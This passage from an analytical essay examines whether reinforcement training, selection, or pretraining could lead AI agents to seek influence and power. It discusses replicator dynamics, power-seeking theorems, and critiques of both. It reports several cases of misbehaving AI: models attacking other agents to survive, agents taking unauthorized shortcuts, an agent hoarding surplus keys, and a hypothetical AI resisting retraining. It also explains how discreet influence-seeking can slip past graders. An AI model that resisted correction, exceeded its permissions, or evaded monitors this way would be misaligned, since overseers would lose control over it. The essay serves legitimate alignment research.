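These percentages are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from about six trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% to 17%. With six trials each, that is a drop from five attacks to one. A difference that large would occur about 8% of the time by chance if the description had no effect.

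Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this behavior comes from pretraining. That is a reasonable guess, because human writing often describes people trying to survive. But they tested released models, which had all been trained further, and models pretrained on similar kinds of text behaved in opposite ways. Testing each model after pretraining and after every later stage would be more informative. Staying alive is also a narrower aim than gaining control, since an agent can flee from poison without seeking influence over anyone.

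### Agents rewarded for control itself

Developers can also build in a drive for control on purpose. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could affect its future from its current state. The agents were not language models and had learned nothing from human text.

Suppose an agent in an open field can reliably reach eight different places, while an agent in a corner can reach only two. Choosing among eight equally likely outcomes takes three bits of information and choosing between two takes one, so the field has an empowerment of three bits and the corner one. In general,

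empowerment of a state s = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

where Z is the skill the agent carries out, S₊ is the state it later ends up in, and I is the information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over the sets of skills the agent could learn. If every skill leads to the same place, I is zero. The researchers trained one policy to carry out many distinguishable skills, and a second policy to move to states where those skills had the most varied results.

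In a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents gathered wood, built a crafting table and made tools. Early in training, they also built shelters and fought off zombies. They completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, although achievements earned no reward. The best earlier method for exploring without such rewards had completed about 5.5. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

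What the agents tried to control depended on what the researchers included in the measure of empowerment. When the measure covered all the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, the robot walked to the middle of its arena, away from the walls. The robot instead went to a ball and stayed near it when the measure covered only the ball's position.

The experiment shows that agents can gather resources and protect themselves without human ancestors or human text. However, control was the task, so these agents were not seeking more of it than the task needed. Of these systems, they most resemble a person with an inborn drive, except that we know who gave them the drive. The experiment doesn't show whether a system rewarded for something else would develop a drive for control.

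### Varying whether influence pays

None of these experiments let models gain influence during training and varied whether doing so increased their reward. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied whether a shortcut was useful, but only when they tested the models. To study reinforcement, researchers would have to vary the reward for gaining influence while the model is learning.

Researchers could train several copies of one saved model on the same office tasks, where every copy could ask for a larger budget or wider permissions. The extra control would help some copies finish the work, and so raise their reward, but would make no difference for the others. Both groups would need to earn about the same reward overall, or the first group might change simply because it had been more successful. The researchers would then give all the copies unfamiliar jobs, some where more control helps and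 some where it is useless.

| If the source is | Copies for which control had paid | Copies for which it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Seek control in new jobs, even where it is useless | Seek little |
| Motives from pretraining | Seek control to about the same degree as before RL | The same |
| Calculation | Seek control only where it helps | The same |

The starting model would have to ask for extra control at least occasionally, because RL can't strengthen behavior that never appears. Each group would also need several copies, since two training runs with identical rewards can turn out differently. Finally, it would have to be obvious which jobs extra control doesn't help with. Otherwise, a copy might ask for control based on a reasonable inference that it would help as it had in training, and this would look like a habit.

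## What carries over from people to agents trained by reward

The same equation can describe both reinforcement, which changes how one learner behaves, and selection, which changes who holds a position. If a tactic would spread through a firm because the firm promotes people who use it, it would also come to dominate the behavior of a single employee who repeats whatever has been rewarded. The equation also gives the conditions that must hold before an AI agent trained by reward will learn to seek influence.

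### The same push on a habit and on a workforce

In 1973 the economist John Cross described a simple learner that has no beliefs and makes no plans. It picks its actions at random, each with some probability. When an action is rewarded, its probability moves part of the way towards 100%, and the probabilities of the other actions fall to compensate. A larger reward causes a larger move.

Suppose a manager who learns this way can start a project either by gaining influence, such as a say over another team's schedule, or by going straight to work. She gains influence first 5% of the time. Her projects succeed 70% of the time when she does and 50% of the time when she goes straight to work. After each success, the probability that she uses the same tactic again rises by 1% of its distance from 100%. So a success after gaining influence raises the probability that she does so again from 5% to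 5.95%, while a success after going straight to work lowers it to 4.95%.

The influence tactic gains more from each of its successes than it loses from each success of the alternative, but the alternative has many more successes. Suppose 10,000 such managers each start one project. About 500 gain influence first, and 350 of them succeed, adding 0.95 percentage points each, or 332.5 in total. Of the other 9,500, about 4,750 succeed, subtracting 0.05 points each, or 237.5 in total. The net gain is 95 points, or 0.0095 points per manager.

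Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that the average change under Cross's rule always has the same form:

expected change in p = p(u − ū)

Here p is the probability of a tactic, u is its average payoff, and ū is the average payoff of everything the learner does. For the manager, ū is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the push is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. Her step of 1% reduces this to 0.000095.

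Now suppose nobody in a firm learns. Five percent of its managers always gain influence first and the rest never do. When managers leave, the firm replaces them with people who work as its successful managers do. The push on the 5% is again p(u − ū), which biologists call the replicator equation. It also equals the covariance from Price's equation, since 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.5) is 0.0095 too. Someone who saw only that the firm's overall rate of influence-seeking had risen could not tell whether its managers had learned or been replaced.

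In both cases the push is zero if nobody ever tries the tactic, or if it pays no better than the alternative.

The equation describes an average. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that replicator dynamics leave out the randomness of actual learning, and in a single career that randomness can matter more than the average. If the manager's learning steps were large, a few lucky early projects could make either habit permanent.

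Language models follow a similar equation. A common kind of RL compares several completions of one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behavior that appears in a fraction π of completions, with an average advantage of Ā, gains log-weight in proportion to π × Ā. With the manager's numbers, the standard deviation of success is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.19/0.5 = 0.38 and the product is 0.019, which equals p(u − ū) divided by the standard deviation.

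The Beam formula differs from Cross's rule in one important way. It describes growth in the logarithm of a behavior's weight, which is growth relative to the behavior's present size. Under Cross's rule, a tactic that starts at 0.1% grows about as fast, relative to its size, as one that starts at 5%. Under the Beam formula, its relative growth is almost 50 times slower. What a model already does before RL should therefore matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect.

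The Beam developers found that the model's behavior before RL predicted its behavior afterward, but that RL could still greatly change how common a behavior was. Their predictions improved when they combined a behavior's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward.

### What has to be true for RL to teach influence-seeking

An agent can learn to gain influence only if its training tasks let it gain some. A model that answers arithmetic questions cannot gain control over anything, but one that does office work on a simulated network may be able to ask for a larger budget or wider permissions.

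The extra control also has to make up for the time spent gaining it before the grader scores the task. Suppose an agent completes one unit of work per step. It can spend ten steps persuading an administrator to give it more machines, after which it completes 1.5 units per step. In a 20-step task, this reduces its output from 20 units to 15. In a 50-step task, it increases its output from 50 units to 60. Both approaches produce 30 units in a 30-step task, so gaining control first will increase output more often if developers train agents on longer tasks.

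A trait such as influence-seeking can spread by accompanying whatever raises the score, even if it does not raise the score itself, as in the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues. They compare this to the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer males with long tails even though the tails do not help the males hold territory. They also tested the idea on a small language model, rewarded only for correct answers to multiple-choice sums. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the version of the training. They measured how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model. The covariance between this tendency and the changes in probability closely matched the measured change in the tendency during training. Influence-seeking could spread in the same way if, for example, the models that check their work most thoroughly also tend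 to ask for the widest access.

Finally, the agent has to try the tactic. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many models probably finish RL without learning some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. If a crude version of a trick lowers the model's reward a few times early in training, the model may also stop trying anything similar and never discover a subtler version that would have earned more.

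Even when all of these conditions hold, control that raises the score is arguably what the task needs, just as the claims manager needed her first 13 hires. The agent seeks influence in the strict sense only when it keeps gathering control in places where more is useless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Nobody had rewarded it for surplus keys, and it had no evolved desire for them, but it had learned to value keys because they were useful and kept collecting them when more no longer helped.

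### Careers and training runs

A claims manager might ask for more staff 20 times in ten years. If she learned by Cross's rule with a step of 1%, that would raise her use of the influence tactic from 5% to about 5.2%. Even the small training run by Soubki and colleagues scored 12,800 answers (100 updates, 16 questions per update and eight answers per question). With the same step, that many trials would raise use of the tactic from 5% to more than 99.9%.

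People therefore can't form much of a habit over a career unless they learn far more from each success than this. They probably do, because a person can think about why a request worked and apply the lesson to other requests. But that makes human learning harder to distinguish from calculation. An RL agent can form a habit through repetition alone, from advantages too small for a manager to notice.

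The manager also keeps the extra staff she gains, and having them next year makes her next request easier. In most RL, every attempt at a task, called an episode, starts from the same point, so an agent that obtained wider permissions in one episode starts the next without them. Its influence does not build up during training, although its habit of seeking influence may. Once a company deploys the agent where permissions last, the habit could have effects it never had in training.

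Some agents already have shared memory, which is a partial exception to these resets. When many copies of a model can read and write the same memory, what one copy writes can affect the others. Mallen points out that this adds a second kind of selection, among the notes themselves, though he considers current ideas about how it would work speculative.

The source of the reward also differs. The manager's rewards come from people she can win over, and she may one day sit on the committee that sets bonuses. An agent's reward usually comes from a program or another model. Controlling that grader would earn the agent more reward than any other kind of control, but only if it changed the score used in training. An agent that only edited a copy of the score in a log file would get no extra reward, so RL would not reinforce the editing.

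People also learn from more than outside reward. If they have an inborn liking for status, a seat on a committee is itself rewarding, whatever it does for their work. Suppose gaining influence first succeeds 50% of the time, the same as going straight to work, but the manager enjoys the influence as much as an extra 20 percentage points of success. Her u is then 0.7 again, and the push is the same 0.0095. She would learn to seek influence even though the firm's rewards did not favor it, and a researcher who knew only about her bonuses and targets would have trouble explaining why.

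An RL agent's training updates use only its developers' score, so gaining influence would not be reinforced unless it raised that score. Even if there is good evidence that people learn to seek influence through success, an RL agent may learn it less readily from the same successes.

### Does training favor influence-seekers?

The best-known argument that selection carries over to AI agents comes from Christiano. Commenting on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman summarized it as the idea that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they become more common if people produce them, even by accident, and fail to weed them out. Christiano agreed, and added that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that he did not mean skill at persuading people. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid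 catastrophe.

Shulman's condition about weeding out matters a great deal. Suppose influence-seeking succeeds 70% of the time, the alternative succeeds 50% of the time, and a grader gives no reward when it catches influence-seeking. Training favors the alternative once the grader catches more than about 29% of cases. But suppose the tactic has an open form that the grader catches 40% of the time and a discreet form that it catches 10% of the time. The open form then succeeds 42% of the time and dies out, while the discreet form succeeds 63% of the time and spreads. Weeding that works on average can therefore still leave the influence-seeking that is hardest to detect.

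Mallen makes a similar point about developers, who test a finished model and retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. If developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants only reward will accept, even though it knows they will then try to remove that tendency. An AI that wants to stay in use will refuse, so it may survive the test that removes the first AI.

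Mallen calls the second kind an influence-seeker, where "influence" means influence over the AI's own behavior rather than over people and resources. His model treats that behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that push the AI towards certain actions. RL strengthens the patterns that lead to reward. An influence-seeking pattern chooses actions according to how much they will help it keep shaping the AI's behavior. It might do this by acquiring money or permissions, or just by doing good work.

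In this model, a simple habit of gathering resources does not score best by itself. A coding agent that gathered resources but never wrote code would earn nothing, so it needs other motives too. Mallen describes a "kludge" of many narrow motives, each useful in some kind of task, that could earn as much reward as a single ambition to stay in use. If developers train on only a few kinds of task, such a mixture may be all the agent needs.

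Reward therefore can't determine which of these the model will end up with. To predict that, Mallen relies on what he calls priors, such as the habits a model has from pretraining and how simple a motive is for a neural network to represent. Some of these priors favor different motives. There are many more long-term goals that would make an AI want to stay in use than ways of wanting reward, which favors the long-term goals. But an AI that wants reward directly can reason faster, because it doesn't have to work out how staying in use would serve its goal.

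Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is similarly cautious. It treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that selection would favor most, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to ask for whatever the reward favors, so that a model can earn full reward by following them.

*Physics of RL* offers a reason why training might favor a general motive, such as reward-seeking, over a mixture of narrow ones. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind is practiced in 1,000 episodes, while a habit that helps everywhere is practiced in all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick gets only 100 episodes and the habit still gets 10,000. In the essay's mathematical model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more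 likely, and the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail.

According to a footnote, much of the same discussion could apply to power-seeking, but this is less obvious than it sounds. The model assumes that the general motive helps on average and that skill at pursuing it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Skill at working out what a grader will reward may carry over well, because most RL tasks have a grader. Skill at gaining power may carry over less well, because getting a larger computing budget and getting a seat on a committee take rather different skills, and many tasks offer neither.

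The essay's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, does similar work. It introduces a method for separating the training pressures that change a trait during RL, and tests it on several models and training setups. Researchers could apply this method to influence-seeking to check whether the trait spread because control raised the score or because the trait accompanied something else that raised it.

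Results on reward-seeking itself are mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues saw it grow over one RL run of o3, but a researcher blogging as vigji did not find the effect when trying the method on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

### Competition between AI systems

The same equation can describe a market, with p as the share of customers who use a certain kind of AI system. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that companies and armies will compete by handing more and more work to AI systems, and that the systems that spread will be those good at gaining and keeping power. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on a more modest system may lose business to one that doesn't.

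Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection does not always produce selfishness. Dogs and cattle descend from wild animals that competed for food and mates, but people chose which ones would breed, often the docile ones. AI development so far looks more like breeding than life in the wild, because developers and customers decide which systems to keep and can prefer obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

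Much of this disagreement is about how well people can see what they are choosing. A farmer can tell when a bull is aggressive, but a customer who buys a system because it finishes more projects may not know that it does so by acquiring permissions. The customer's choice then favors any tactic that raises the number of finished projects. In the earlier example, customers would have to notice and reject the tactic about 29% of the time to stop it from spreading. An AI system might also behave well only until it has been chosen, which breeders never had to worry about with animals.

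In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler questions the comparison with animals. He argues that people expect an intelligent system to want survival and control because every intelligent being they know evolved. Developers select AI systems for doing tasks, so he sees no reason to expect those drives in them. This is a good argument against assuming an inborn drive in an agent that has learned only from reward. It is weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing, and it doesn't rule out a habit like the one the key-collecting agent acquired.

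### Power as a means to most ends

Calculation could also lead an agent to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, supports this with a theorem based on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle in one of two other states, A or B. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Of the six possible orders, shutting down is best in the two where it is worth 3, and staying on is best in the other four. In general, when one action leads to a larger set of possible futures that includes a copy of the futures another action leads to, at least as many rearrangements of the values favor the first action as favor the second.

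Thorstad objects that such a count is little evidence of how any actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, far more rearrangements would make him a criminal. But he was never likely to end up with any of them, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random, and training doesn't shape an agent's values at random either.

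He also uses the counting argument against itself. He replaces the shutdown state in the example with four connected states in which the agent only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. A sheep-counting state now comes first in two thirds of the possible rankings of the six states by value, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If a sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is worth about as much as another, then the number of states was already a poor guide to its choice in the original example.

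In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answer the first objection by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, rather than all possible goals. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown if it faces a choice about it in a new situation. But the result still depends on how likely each of these goals is, and Thorstad argues that some goals are much easier to end up with than others.

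He mainly argues against the further claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This argument is weaker against ordinary influence-seeking. Many people who would never rob a bank have asked for a larger budget than they needed, and the claims manager didn't have to break the law to have 15 surplus employees.

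Thorstad thinks language models have scruples too. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that pretraining passes on scruples as well as ambition. But it is easy to refuse an atrocity in a conversation, and in a study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models working on office-like tasks took unauthorized shortcuts in about 5% of attempts.

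### What each explanation would predict

Evidence about people applies differently to an agent that starts with random actions and learns only from reward than to a language model that first learned from human text.

| If the main source in organizations is | An agent trained from scratch | A pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Shows no influence-seeking at first, and develops it only where control raises its score | Develops it in the same conditions but sooner, because it already tries such tactics now and then |
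| Selection | Changes little in training, but developers may release the copies that seek influence most | The same, with larger differences between the models that developers choose from |
| Prior drive | Shows none unless its developers build one in | Shows some before RL, as far as human text conveys the drive |

If reinforcement is the main source of influence-seeking, developers should look at what the training tasks reward. An agent trained from scratch might never discover a complicated tactic such as joining a committee, since it would have to find every step by chance. A language model could draw on descriptions of committees in its training text. It may also recognize what a larger budget and wider permissions have in common, which could help a habit of seeking one carry over to the other. The same understanding could help it learn limits on seeking either.

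If selection is the main source of influence-seeking, the choice of which model to release matters most. Suppose developers train ten copies and release the best performer, and influence-seeking has a correlation of 0.3 with performance. The released copy will then average about 0.46 standard deviations more influence-seeking than the ten as a group. That difference is tiny if the copies are nearly identical, but it could be substantial when a company chooses among models from different developers.

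Selection among people could also affect a language model through its training text. If firms promote ambitious people, most writing about successful executives describes ambitious people. A model told to act as a successful executive might imitate the ambition along with the competence, even though no one selected the model for ambition.

If people have an inborn drive for influence, researchers should look for a language model's imitation of it right after pretraining. Further RL should make the imitation fade if seeking influence takes time and never raises the model's score, because the score is the only reward the model receives. A person who enjoys status, by contrast, keeps receiving that private reward even in a job where influence brings nothing else.
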